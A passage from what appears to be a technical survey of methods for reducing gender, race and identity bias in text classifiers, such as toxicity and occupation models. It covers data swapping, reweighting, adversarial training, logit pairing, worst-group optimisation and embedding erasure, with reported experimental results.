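Template sentences are much easier to judge than real comments. The toxic ones contain an obvious word such as "hate", and none of the templates contains irony, a quoted insult or an indirect threat. Like the artificial sentences used to test Perspective, the templates can't show how many real comments the network still misjudges. The ordinary test set can't show this either, because perhaps 160 of its 31,866 comments contain "gay", and misjudging many of those would hardly change the overall AUC. The team also chose the identity terms by hand, so bias could still affect a group missing from their list. Dixon and colleagues mention "black" and "white" as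 particularly difficult, because both words have many uses unrelated to race.

### Swapping gendered words

A classifier trained on a collection of 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist, labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, attribute such errors to the data. The collection's creators had searched for terms such as "feminazi", so the sexist tweets often mentioned women, and there were too few harmless tweets about women to compensate.

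Gender swapping adds a copy of each tweet with the same label but with every gendered word replaced by its counterpart. A harmless "You are a good woman" produces a harmless "You are a good man", and a sexist tweet about women produces a sexist tweet about men. "Woman" then occurs as often as "man" under each label, so the classifier should learn similar weights for the two words. Both weights can still be high if gendered words in general are more common in sexist tweets. "Feminazi" has no male counterpart, so swapping leaves it in place.

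Park and colleagues measured the effect of swapping on 576 pairs of artificial sentences that differed only in gender. In a recurrent network, swapping reduced the false negative equality difference from 0.301 to 0.044 and the false positive difference from 0.254 to 0.040. The AUC on ordinary tweets fell from 0.887 to 0.879. In a convolutional network, which picks out short phrases, the differences fell by less, from 0.305 to 0.164 and from 0.263 to 0.104, with a similar loss of AUC. Word embeddings from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes did little on their own, but combining them with swapping gave the fairest results. In the recurrent network, the combination reduced the differences to 0.006 and 0.027, with an AUC of 0.873.

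After swapping, the recurrent network treated men and women alike but was still poor at telling abusive sentences from harmless ones. Its AUC on the artificial sentences rose only from 0.633 to 0.657. Training it first on a larger collection of 60,000 abusive and ordinary tweets raised this AUC to 0.761, though the gender differences remained large. Networks trained only on the larger collection had gender differences of at most 0.045 without any remedy, perhaps because its creators had sampled the tweets more systematically. The larger collection's labels cover abuse in general, so it can't simply replace a dataset about sexism.

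### Equal numbers and equal shares

In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) say that training data have "overamplification bias" when more comments mention some identity groups than others. They chose the name because training can exaggerate this imbalance. The data have "sample bias" when the toxic share of those comments differs between groups. If 1,000 comments mention Christians and 200 mention Muslims, and 10% of each are toxic, the data have overamplification bias but not sample bias.

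The team compared two remedies on 400,000 comments, using 40% of them for training. In one, they copied each comment for every other group within the same attribute, so a comment about Muslims also appeared as one about Christians and one about Jews. In the other, they generated variations of toxic comments until about the same share of the comments about each group was toxic.

For RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, the identity swaps raised the AUC from 0.851 to 0.873 and cut the TPR gap between religious groups from 16 points to 0.3. The generated comments cut that gap to 7.1 points and lowered the AUC to 0.842. The swaps widened the TPR gap between racial groups from 1.1 to 3.8 points, but they made RoBERTa less sensitive to the race mentioned. Changing the race moved the predicted probability by an average of 0.006, down from 0.024.

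Elsafoury and colleagues conclude that overamplification affects fairness more than sample bias does. The experiment does not separate the two, because copying every comment for every group gives the groups equal shares of toxic comments as well as equal numbers of comments. The generated comments also raised the toxic share, which had been between 5% and 20%, to about half, and this by itself would lead to more false positives. The test comments came from the same kind of identity swaps as the training copies. The results are better evidence that identity swaps work than that overamplification is the main cause of bias.

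### Weighting by group and label

Instead of creating new texts, a developer can change how much the existing ones count. To remove the correlation between an attribute value $a$ and a label $y$, each text receives the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and that "gay" appears in 50 comments, of which 30 are toxic. If the word and the label were unrelated, only 5 of the 50 would be toxic. Reweighting therefore multiplies the loss on each toxic comment with "gay" by 5/30, or 0.17, and the loss on each harmless one, such as "I am a gay man", by 45/20, or 2.25. Resampling has a similar effect, by repeating the harmless comments and discarding some of the toxic ones. In both cases 20 harmless comments count as 45, and a large network may memorise them without learning how else people use the word. Dixon and colleagues avoided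 this by adding new texts. Other methods change the weights during training to favour whichever group has the highest loss, which makes the reweighting part of the training objective.

Weighting requires someone to know which words matter. *UNMASK* automates the search. A language model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the meaning, and the program checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. For every pattern that passes this check, the program draws equal numbers of texts with and without the pattern under each label, and retrains the classifier's last layer on them.

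On about 269,000 public comments, this raised BERT's accuracy in the worst of 16 groups (eight identities combined with two labels) from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% in the worst group using identity labels assigned by people. A simpler search for the ten single words most associated with a label found only insults, and balancing the data on those words raised worst-group accuracy only to 64.8%.

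The automatic search found six of the eight identities but missed "male" and "female", so a developer who already suspects gender bias should add gender to the list by hand. The search also misses any pattern that a line of code cannot test for, such as a style of writing.

### Removing the words a classifier relies on

Scrubbing, as in *Bias in Bios*, deletes words on a list fixed in advance. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds the list from the classifier's predictions. Its program ranks words by their estimated contribution to those predictions, and the language model GPT-3.5 marks those that refer to any of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law. The program then either deletes the marked words from the training texts or removes every sentence that contains one, and the developer retrains the classifier.

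In one of their examples, BERT gave a toxicity probability of 0.88 to a harmless comment that ends "If you are gay, you are not judged". If this comment were in the training data, word removal would change the ending to "If you are, you are not judged" and leave the label unchanged, so the classifier would have to learn from the remaining words.

Of the 400 words that contributed most to BERT's toxic predictions, 93 referred to protected characteristics. Deleting such words from the training data and retraining reduced the number to 40, and deleting whole sentences that contained them reduced it to 37. The F1 score rose from 0.815 to 0.828 with word removal and stayed almost the same with sentence removal, while the AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.981 with either method. Replacing the words with synonyms worked less well, partly because a synonym can name the same group.

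On a sentiment task, word removal did not reduce the number of words referring to protected characteristics among the 200 that most strongly indicated a negative text. There were 16 before the removal and 16 afterwards. Of the later 16, 14 were new, so the classifier now relied on other words of the same kind. Removing whole sentences reduced the number to 8. The F1 score stayed at 0.96 with both methods. On the Bias in Bios dataset, word removal reduced the number of gendered words among the top 400 for "nurse" from 11 to 2, and the F1 score fell from 0.939 to 0.932.

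These results show how many such words a classifier relies on, but not whether it makes equal errors for men and women. The count also depends on who marks the words. GPT-3.5 marked 93 of the 400 toxic words, while two experts marked 72 and 66. A fixed list of 51 terms from earlier research would have identified only 9.

### Matching a word's true effect

Deleting a word also deletes any real evidence it provides. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) give the example of a film review that contains "8/10". The rating can mislead a classifier if the rest of the review is clearly negative, but it helps if the text is ambiguous. They argue that a classifier should give each word its true effect on the label, which may or may not be zero.

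They define this effect as the average change in the label when the word is added and everything else stays the same:

$$\tau = E\left[g(X,1) - g(X,0)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the rest of the text and $g$ is the probability of a positive label with the word (1) or without it (0). Comparing comments that contain "kill" with those that don't would overstate the effect, because comments with "kill" often contain other violent words. A trained classifier $\hat{g}$ can score each comment with and without the word, but it may have learned the same confusion. Bansal and Sharma therefore add a correction based on its errors:

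$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat{g}(X_i,1)-\hat{g}(X_i,0)\right] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha_i\left(y_i - \hat{g}_i\right)$$

where $y_i$ is the label of comment $i$ and $\hat{g}_i$ is the classifier's prediction for it. If $p_i$ is the probability that a comment like this one contains the word, the ideal weight $\alpha_i$ is $1/p_i$ for comments with the word and $-1/(1-p_i)$ for those without it. An otherwise peaceful comment that contains "kill" gets a large weight, since no other violent words can explain its label. But when $p_i$ is close to zero, a small mistake in estimating it changes the weight enormously. They avoid this by training a network to estimate $\alpha_i$ directly. In a test with a known effect of 50 percentage points, their estimate was off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 17.4 for the classifier alone and 31.4 for the version that estimates $p_i$.

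The next step is to copy the training texts with the word added or removed, and to change some of the copies' labels to match the word's estimated effect. Suppose 90% of comments without the word are harmless, and adding the word is estimated to raise the toxic share by 9 percentage points. A tenth of the harmless comments are then relabeled as toxic when the word is added, which raises the toxic share from 10% to 19%. If the effect is set to zero, every copy keeps its original label, as in gender swapping.

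They tested this on comments in which they had strengthened the correlation between "kill" and toxicity, and on film reviews, some of which contained ratings. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent for four groups, split by which of the two labels a text has and whether it contains the word or, for reviews, a rating.

| Method | All comments | Harmless comments with "kill" | Average of the four comment groups | All reviews | Average of the four review groups |
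|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.4 | 5.8 | 65.2 | 89.0 | 56.3 |
| Word or rating deleted | 78.4 | 15.2 | 66.0 | 78.7 | 76.8 |
| Resampled by group and label | 77.3 | 28.3 | 67.5 | 77.5 | 74.2 |
| Copies with zero effect | 78.9 | 11.6 | 65.9 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| Copies with estimated effect | 79.7 | 10.1 | 66.3 | 89.4 | 63.4 |

Using the estimated effect gave the highest overall accuracy on both datasets, but the classifier still misclassified about 90% of the harmless comments containing "kill". Resampling improved accuracy on those comments far more, but lowered overall accuracy by about 2 points. On the reviews, training with zero-effect copies gave slightly lower overall accuracy than training with estimated-effect copies, but higher accuracy for the average group. The training sets had only about 5,000 comments and 1,354 reviews, which put methods that discard texts at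 a disadvantage.

The argument is weaker for identity terms, because the method estimates a word's effect on the annotators' labels. In a large collection of public comments, "gay" raised the probability of a toxic label by an estimated 22 points and "black" by 13, while "guys" had almost no effect. Bansal and Sharma suggest that the first two figures may reflect biased annotators, in which case a classifier that matched those figures would reproduce the bias. They let the developer set the effect of such words to zero, but the developer then has to decide which effects are legitimate.

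### Filtering and relabelling tweets in dialect

Automated filters are meant to remove biased examples without a list of words. They discard "easy" texts and keep harder ones, on the assumption that a classifier can get the easy ones right by using spurious correlations. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested such filters on 86,000 tweets. One filter, AFLite, discarded tweets that most of a set of simple classifiers labelled correctly. Another, DataMaps, tracked a network during training and kept the tweets that were hardest for it to learn. Each filter kept a third of the training data.

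Filtering the training data worked fairly well for identity terms. Training on the hardest third of the data cut the false positive rate from 10.2% to 6.3% on tweets that mention a minority group inoffensively, and accuracy rose slightly. Filtering helped less with African American English.

| Training data | Correlation between dialect and toxic label | False positive rate on African American English | F1 score, all tweets | Gap in share flagged, Black and white authors |
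|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.41 | 16.8% | 92.3 | 5.4 points |
| Random third | 0.40 | 16.7% | 92.2 | 5.0 points |
| Third kept by AFLite | 0.36 | 16.8% | 91.9 | 4.3 points |
| Hardest third | 0.29 | 13.7% | 92.6 | 5.3 points |
| All tweets, some relabelled | 0.35 | 12.7% | 91.6 | 3.7 points |

The gaps in the last column come from a separate set of tweets by users who had reported their race. Training on the hardest third of the data lowered the false positive rate on the dialect but barely changed the gap between Black and white authors. A filter selects examples without correcting their labels. If annotators misread the dialect and marked a harmless tweet as toxic, the wrong label may make the tweet hard for the network to learn, and the filter will then keep it.

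Zhou and colleagues therefore tried to correct the labels. They asked GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to take the tweets labelled toxic that were in African American English and rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. One tweet used a swear word in asking people to retweet if they liked something. GPT-3 rewrote it as "Retweet if you like this!", so they relabelled it. The method changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

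Relabelling gave the lowest false positive rate on the dialect and the smallest gap between authors, and it lowered F1 by 0.7 points. That loss may not be real, because the test tweets kept their original, possibly biased labels. The rewriting often removed swear words as well as features of the dialect, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two had misled the annotators. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English and can produce toxic text. They recommend that speakers of the dialect label the tweets.

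### Training on synthetic text

Developers who lack examples can also generate new texts with a language model, but this may introduce more bias than it removes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such models over-represent the most common patterns in their training data. A classifier or language model trained on their output may learn exaggerated versions of the original stereotypes, and training on that model's output can exaggerate them further.

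Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, used the Bias in Bios dataset to test the effect of repeatedly training a model on its own output. They first trained a small language model on 27,752 biographies, with equal numbers from each occupation. The model received the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each biography and wrote the rest. They trained it on the results and repeated the process five times. After each round, they gave it real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct occupation and a similar one.

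The root mean square TPR gap between men and women rose from 13.2 points after training on human text to 19.4 after five rounds, while accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.4%. Among nurses, the gap in women's favour grew from 9 to 43 points. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6, so a developer who tracked only perplexity would have thought the model was improving. But the team measured perplexity on each round's own training data, and text written by a model is usually easier to predict. The score on a general knowledge test did fall, from 42.1% to 32.1%, but most of that drop came after the TPR gap had started to grow.

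Restarting from the original model in every round slowed the damage to general knowledge, but the TPR gap still reached 17.9 points. When the model wrote whole biographies from three examples instead of completing real ones, the gap rose to 18.8 points in the second round and then fell to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model had also become worse at recognising occupations, with an accuracy of 71.7% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

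## Experiments that change the training objective

Balancing the training data does not stop a network from representing race or gender. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative, with equal numbers of each from Black and white authors. A separate classifier could still recover the author's race from the network's representation 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer can discourage this by adding a second term to the loss, so that training no longer optimizes for accuracy alone.

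### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses three components. An encoder $h$ turns the text $x$ into a representation, a task classifier $c$ predicts the label $y$ from it, and an adversary $d$ tries to predict the sensitive attribute $a$ from the same representation. The adversary minimises its own loss, $L(d(h(x)), a)$. The encoder and the task classifier minimise

$$L(c(h(x)),\, y) - \lambda\, L(d(h(x)),\, a)$$

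Because of the minus sign, the encoder benefits when the adversary does badly. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the remedy.

All three components learn at the same time, using a technique called gradient reversal. For each batch of texts, the program computes both losses and works backwards through the network to find how each parameter affects them. The adversary's parameters change in the direction that improves its predictions. When the calculation reaches the encoder, the program multiplies the adversary's contribution by $-\lambda$. An encoder parameter $\theta$ therefore changes by

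$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The encoder learns to ignore words that help the adversary but not the task classifier. If a word helps both, whether the encoder keeps it depends on $\lambda$.

### What the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg tested the method on two collections of tweets. One had race labels estimated from the words in the tweets and the users' locations. The other had the gender and age of 436 users. The tasks were to predict sentiment, using emojis as labels, and to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user.

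After 50 passes through the sentiment data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, so the encoder's output seemed to contain no usable information about race. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same design as the adversary and on the same tweets. The attacker predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, an attacker reached 59.7%.

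| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, with adversary | Leakage, ordinary training | Leakage, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |
| Sentiment, race (skewed data) | 79.5% | 76.8% | 73.5% | 60.6% |

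At 59.7% leakage, the attacker is wrong about two tweets in five, but a classifier built on this representation could still give one group a positive prediction about 19 percentage points more often than the other. The attacker's own predictions of race differ between the groups by that much. The 19-point gap is an upper limit for that attacker, and the sentiment classifier may have a much smaller gap.

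In the skewed data, one racial group wrote 80% of the positive tweets and the other wrote 80% of the negative ones. Sentiment accuracy was higher here, presumably because race helped to predict the label. The attacker was still trained on balanced data, so it couldn't score well by inferring race from sentiment. The adversary removed more than half of the leakage above chance and lowered sentiment accuracy by 2.7 points.

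Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary. On the balanced sentiment data, making it larger did not reduce leakage, and raising $\lambda$ to 5 reduced the sentiment classifier to chance accuracy. Five adversaries with different starting values reduced leakage to 54.8%, with a sentiment accuracy of 63.8%, but with ten adversaries the sentiment classifier learned nothing. On the skewed data, five adversaries reduced leakage to 58.6% and accuracy to 71.5%, while two adversaries left leakage at 70.8%, worse than with one. No setting worked best across all tasks, so a developer would have to train many versions and test each with a new attacker.

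### Why a defeated adversary proves little

An adversary trains while the encoder keeps changing, whereas an attacker trains on a fixed representation. The encoder can therefore fool the current adversary by encoding race in a form that the adversary doesn't detect. Memorising the training tweets does not explain the result, because attackers also recovered the attributes from those tweets at least 58% of the time.

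Rare words explain some of the leakage. The attackers most consistently identified the writers of tweets containing uncommon words, which the encoder had few chances to adjust during training. Elazar and Goldberg also combined parts of two encoders, one trained normally and one trained against five adversaries. Leakage was 67.8% with the normal encoder's recurrent network and the adversarially trained encoder's word embeddings, and 59.3% with the reverse combination. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined words, so deleting rare words would not fix it.

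A classifier may still use the attribute even when an attacker fails to predict it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) describes two representations that both predict profession perfectly and leave the adversary with 50% accuracy in predicting gender. Training selects the one that mixes in gender, because it separates the professions by a wider margin. The invented scores below show how this can happen. Positive scores mean "surgeon", negative scores mean "nurse", and each row describes the same number of people.

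| Biography | Evidence from the work described | Added for "he" or "she" | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Female surgeon | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Male nurse | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Female nurse | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Gender can be predicted from the evidence about work, because men and women in each profession have different scores on it. It cannot be predicted from the final scores, yet the classifier still uses the pronoun, and changing "he" to "she" in the male surgeon's biography lowers his score from +2 to 0. In this example the adversary would push the encoder towards using gender. In experiments on sentence pairs, tweets and synthetic data, Kumar and colleagues found that on most datasets adversarial training left about as much of the unwanted attribute in the representation as ordinary training did. A developer therefore needs to measure the flip rate as well as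 leakage.

### Removing the attribute within each label

Removing the attribute completely from the representation can also make errors less equal across groups, because it guarantees demographic parity, which conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compares complete removal with a weaker requirement, that the representation reveal nothing about the attribute among people with the same label. The representations of female and male surgeons would have to look alike, as would those of female and male nurses, but women's representations as a whole could still differ from men's. This requirement guarantees equalized odds, and the guarantee still holds if the share of women who are surgeons changes, provided that biographies within each profession stay the same.

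Parikh and colleagues compared removing a sensitive attribute overall with removing it within each label. On income data, removing it overall reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40, while removing it within each label gave an AUC of 0.86 and a gap of 0.08. On crime data, however, removal within each label widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28. The study used tables and X-ray images, not text, and used a different removal method for the tables because most well-known methods left too much information about the attribute. A developer can apply the same idea to text by training a separate adversary for each label, but the encoder may then hide real differences within a label, such as the different specialisms that male and female surgeons might have.

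### Penalising a link with names

An adversary needs an attribute label for every training text. Romanov and colleagues replaced these labels with people's names, which carry information about gender, race and age. They represented each name by $n_i$, the average of the embeddings of the first and last names. If $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to person $i$'s true occupation, their covariance penalty is

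$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \left\lVert\, E_{i:\,y_i=c}\left[(p_i - \mu_p^c)(n_i - \mu_n^c)\right] \right\rVert$$

where $\mu_p^c$ and $\mu_n^c$ are the averages for occupation $c$. The penalty is large if, among surgeons for example, people with a certain kind of name tend to receive lower probabilities. It compares only people with the same occupation, so it targets something close to equal opportunity. A second version sorts the names into clusters and penalises differences between the clusters' average probabilities. Neither version needs names once the classifier is in use.

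On Bias in Bios, the penalties had little effect. The best result reduced the root mean square TPR gap between men and women from 17.3 to 16.5 points, and the gap between white and non-white people from 5.1 to 4.7. The average TPR across occupations fell from 78.8% to 78.1%. Scrubbing alone reduced the gender gap to 11.1 points and lowered the average TPR only to 78.5%. Overfitting seems to be one reason for the penalties' weak effect. The classifier had over 11,000 word features, and on scrubbed biographies with the stronger cluster penalty, its gender gap was about 5 points on the training texts but 11.2 on new ones.

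On a table of income data, the covariance penalty cut the gender gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points, while the average true positive rate fell from 79.5% to 79.0%. But the dataset had no names, so the researchers generated them from each person's recorded race and gender, which real names indicate less reliably.

### Penalising a change of identity term

Counterfactual logit pairing needs a list of identity terms instead of attribute labels. During training, the program replaces the identity terms in each text $x$ with others to make $x'$, and compares the two scores before they become probabilities. With $z$ as that score, the loss is

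$$L(x, y) + \lambda\,|z(x) - z(x')|$$

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) trained a toxicity classifier with a penalty for scoring paired sentences differently. Without the penalty, the classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 0.98 probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 0.02. These probabilities correspond to scores of about 3.9 and −3.9. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the difference between the scores, so this pair adds $7.8\lambda$ to the loss. After training with $\lambda = 5$, the classifier gave both sentences a probability of 0.14.

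On short harmless comments, swapping identity terms changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.140 with ordinary training, 0.127 with swapped copies added to the training data, and 0.002 with logit pairing at $\lambda = 5$. Logit pairing penalizes differences between the two versions' scores, whereas adding copies only trains the classifier to label both versions correctly. The AUC on ordinary comments stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 with every method. As with Dixon and colleagues' test set, this overall figure is a poor measure of performance on comments that mention identity groups.

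Among comments that mentioned identity terms, the penalised classifier was better than the original at recognising harmless comments and worse at recognising toxic ones. The average TPR gap between identity terms rose from 0.082 to 0.112. The penalised classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. Swapping one identity term for another can change a comment's meaning, since "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" is not. The researchers judged that the toxicity of 27 of the 83 missed comments depended on which group was mentioned. A weaker penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ roughly halved the effect of swaps and slightly reduced the TPR gap, to 0.078.

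Applying the penalty only to harmless comments didn't solve the problem, because the embeddings of the identity terms still became almost interchangeable. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) suggests finding such comments by checking how swapping the group changes a sentence's likelihood, because the swap usually makes a sentence that repeats a stereotype less likely. The penalty also barely transfers to terms that are not on the list, for which Garg and colleagues found that the average effect of a swap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

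A stricter approach, interval bound propagation, calculates an upper limit on the loss over every combination of allowed word substitutions in a text, and training reduces that limit. Pruksachatkun, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, compared this method with adversarial training. Their error gap adds up how far each group's error rates are from the overall rates. It uses both true and false positive rates for comments but only true positive rates for biographies.

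| Method | AUC, comments | Error gap, comments | Accuracy, biographies | Error gap, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.957 | 0.508 | 78.7% | 0.131 |
| Adversarial training | 0.955 | 0.491 | 77.3% | 0.114 |
| Bound over synonyms | 0.913 | 0.184 | 74.3% | 0.127 |
| Bound over synonyms and gendered words | 0.947 | 0.237 | 74.9% | 0.104 |

The bound greatly reduced the gap on comments but also lowered the AUC. The lower AUC matters because a classifier that never predicts "toxic" would also have no gap. On the biographies, adversarial training achieved most of the same improvement with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

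All these penalties act on the classifier's predictions. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tested one that acts on word representations. Their transformer uses European Court of Human Rights judgments to predict which rights the applicant claimed had been violated. The penalty pushes apart the representations of 38 pairs of opposites related to warmth and competence, two dimensions psychologists use to describe stereotypes.

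Over five training runs, the average gap in positive predictions rose from 14.9 to 15.6 points for gender and fell from 11.9 to 11.7 for ethnicity, while F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.656. All three changes are within the normal variation between runs. Randomly shuffled pairs had similar effects, and pairs such as "man" and "woman" did not reduce the gender gap either. The comparison for gender is weak because El Kacemi and colleagues assigned groups by keyword, which left only 69 of 1,000 judgments in one group. The ethnicity groups were larger but also showed no improvement. The classifier may still have other ways to make the same predictions after a few word representations are rearranged.

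### Protecting the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L_i(\theta)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of texts in group $g$. The groups usually combine an attribute with a label, such as harmless comments that mention Muslims. Unlike the fixed weights in the previous section, the emphasis moves during training as one group improves and another falls behind. The method requires attribute labels for all the training texts, and it cannot protect a group that nobody has defined.

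"Just train twice" (JTT) does not use these labels. The developer trains an ordinary classifier, finds the training texts it gets wrong, gives them more weight and trains a second classifier. This assumes that the errors come mostly from groups for which the spurious correlation fails. If many of the errors are mislabelled texts, as they may be in tweets in African American English, the second round of training will give more weight to the wrong labels.

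*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) introduced CCR, which also starts from a first model's errors. If that model misclassifies a tenth of the toxic comments, each of those counts nine times as much as a correctly classified one when CCR retrains the last layer. CCR also removes each number in the representation in turn, and a causal term in the loss rewards reliance on the numbers whose removal makes the correct label less likely.

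The table shows a BERT classifier's accuracy on public comments and on MultiNLI, where the classifier has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In MultiNLI, negations such as "not" are spuriously correlated with contradiction.

| Method | Attribute labels for training texts | Comments, all | Comments, worst group | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, worst group |
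|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 92.6% | 57.4% | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.9% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| JTT | No | 91.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| CCR | No | 90.0% | 70.7% | 80.7% | 75.2% |

On the comments, the three remedies raised accuracy in the worst group by 11.9 to 13.3 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 to 3.7 points. The three differ little, and Zhou and Zhu ran CCR only once. *UNMASK*, which rebalances the data instead, did at least as well in the worst group on a similar test, so a special loss function has no clear advantage here.

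The causal term in CCR also can't distinguish a real reason for a label from a spurious feature that helps on the training data, because removing either makes the correct label less likely. On reviews rewritten in the styles of two authors, the causal term alone raised worst-group accuracy only from 85.0% to 85.8%. Adding the new weights and a step that makes the features less correlated raised it to 88.7%.

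### An adversary without attribute labels

*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) combines the idea behind JTT with adversarial training. At each layer of a transformer, a small detector predicts whether the main classifier will get a text right, without seeing the correct label. If the detector is confident that it will, the method assumes that the classifier is using a simple shortcut and marks the text as biased. It also marks the texts that the classifier gets wrong. An adversary at each layer then tries to distinguish marked texts from the rest, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to prevent this.

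Yin and colleagues trained BERT with adversaries at every layer. To limit the loss of accuracy, they stopped training once accuracy fell to 98% of the highest level reached. In tweet sentiment classification, the root mean square gap in true positive rate (TPR) between racial groups fell from 24.3 to 13.7 points, and accuracy fell from 77.1% to 76.6%. On Bias in Bios, the gender gap fell from 13.5 to 10.1 points and accuracy from 86.9% to 85.7%. With adversaries at only one layer, the gender gap was 12.8 points, which suggests that using every layer matters. Just Train Twice (JTT) reduced the gender gap only to 13.2 points, with an accuracy of 84.9%, so a method designed for the worst group may do little for a TPR gap.

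These are good results for a method that uses no attribute labels, but the explanation for them is doubtful. A text can be easy to classify because it contains a good reason for the label, such as "scalpel" in a surgeon's biography. The researchers also point out that the detectors for the tweets were right more than 79% of the time. Since the main classifier gets about 77% of test tweets right, a detector that always predicted the classifier was right might do almost as well. The method may work for reasons other than finding biased texts, and a developer can't be sure it will reduce a particular bias.

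### Training with guessed attributes

A developer without attribute labels can also guess them, for example from names or photographs, and then use an ordinary fairness penalty. Suppose two groups are the same size, each guess is right with probability $q$, and the errors have nothing to do with the classifier's predictions. The group guessed to be men then contains a share $q$ of men and $1-q$ of women, and the reverse holds for the other group. The gap between the guessed groups is therefore

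$$\text{measured gap} = (2q - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

When 75% of the guesses about the sensitive attribute are right, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 10. A penalty that eliminates the measured gap also eliminates the true one, but a developer who accepts a measured gap of 5 points is accepting a true gap of 10. When only 50% are right, the guesses contain no information about the attribute.

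Errors in guessing gender are seldom independent of the wording a classifier uses. A model that guesses gender from writing style will mistake some women for men because of the same wording that influences an occupation classifier. Closing the gap between the guessed groups can then leave a gap between actual women and men.

*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tested six methods of reducing bias, including adversarial training, using guessed sensitive attributes. One experiment predicted the party of 736 US politicians from their tweets, with three models used to guess their gender. The best of the three had a balanced accuracy of 76.5%, and all were considerably more accurate for men. The fairness measure was the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates divided by the higher, so 1 means demographic parity.

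Without a remedy, the ratio was 0.52. With guessed gender, the best remedy raised it to 0.733, still below the four-fifths threshold. This method repeatedly adjusts the penalty for errors on each group during training until the classifier meets a fairness requirement. With true gender, the best remedy reached 0.939, so guessed labels achieved about half the improvement that true labels did. Accuracy was similar with both. The test set was small, at about 150 politicians, and the ratio does not measure whether errors were equal across groups. Women in US politics are more likely than men to be Democrats, so even a perfect classifier would not reach a ratio of 1.

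The paper recommends using guesses of the sensitive attribute only if at least 75% are right. When the share is close to 75%, it recommends remedies that depend less directly on the attribute. It describes adversarial training as one of the more sensitive remedies, which are suitable when more than about 90% of the guesses are right.

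## Experiments that erase the attribute from representations

Adversarial training changes the encoder, so a developer must retrain an existing model to use it. Erasure edits the representations the encoder produces, using either a formula or a small extra network, without changing the encoder itself. Researchers first used erasure to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings.

### Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

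Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed the best-known method in 2016. It takes pairs such as "she" and "he" and finds the direction $\vec{g}$, of length 1, along which the pairs differ most. Each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", then loses its component along this direction:

$$\vec{w}_\perp = \vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot\vec{g})\,\vec{g}$$

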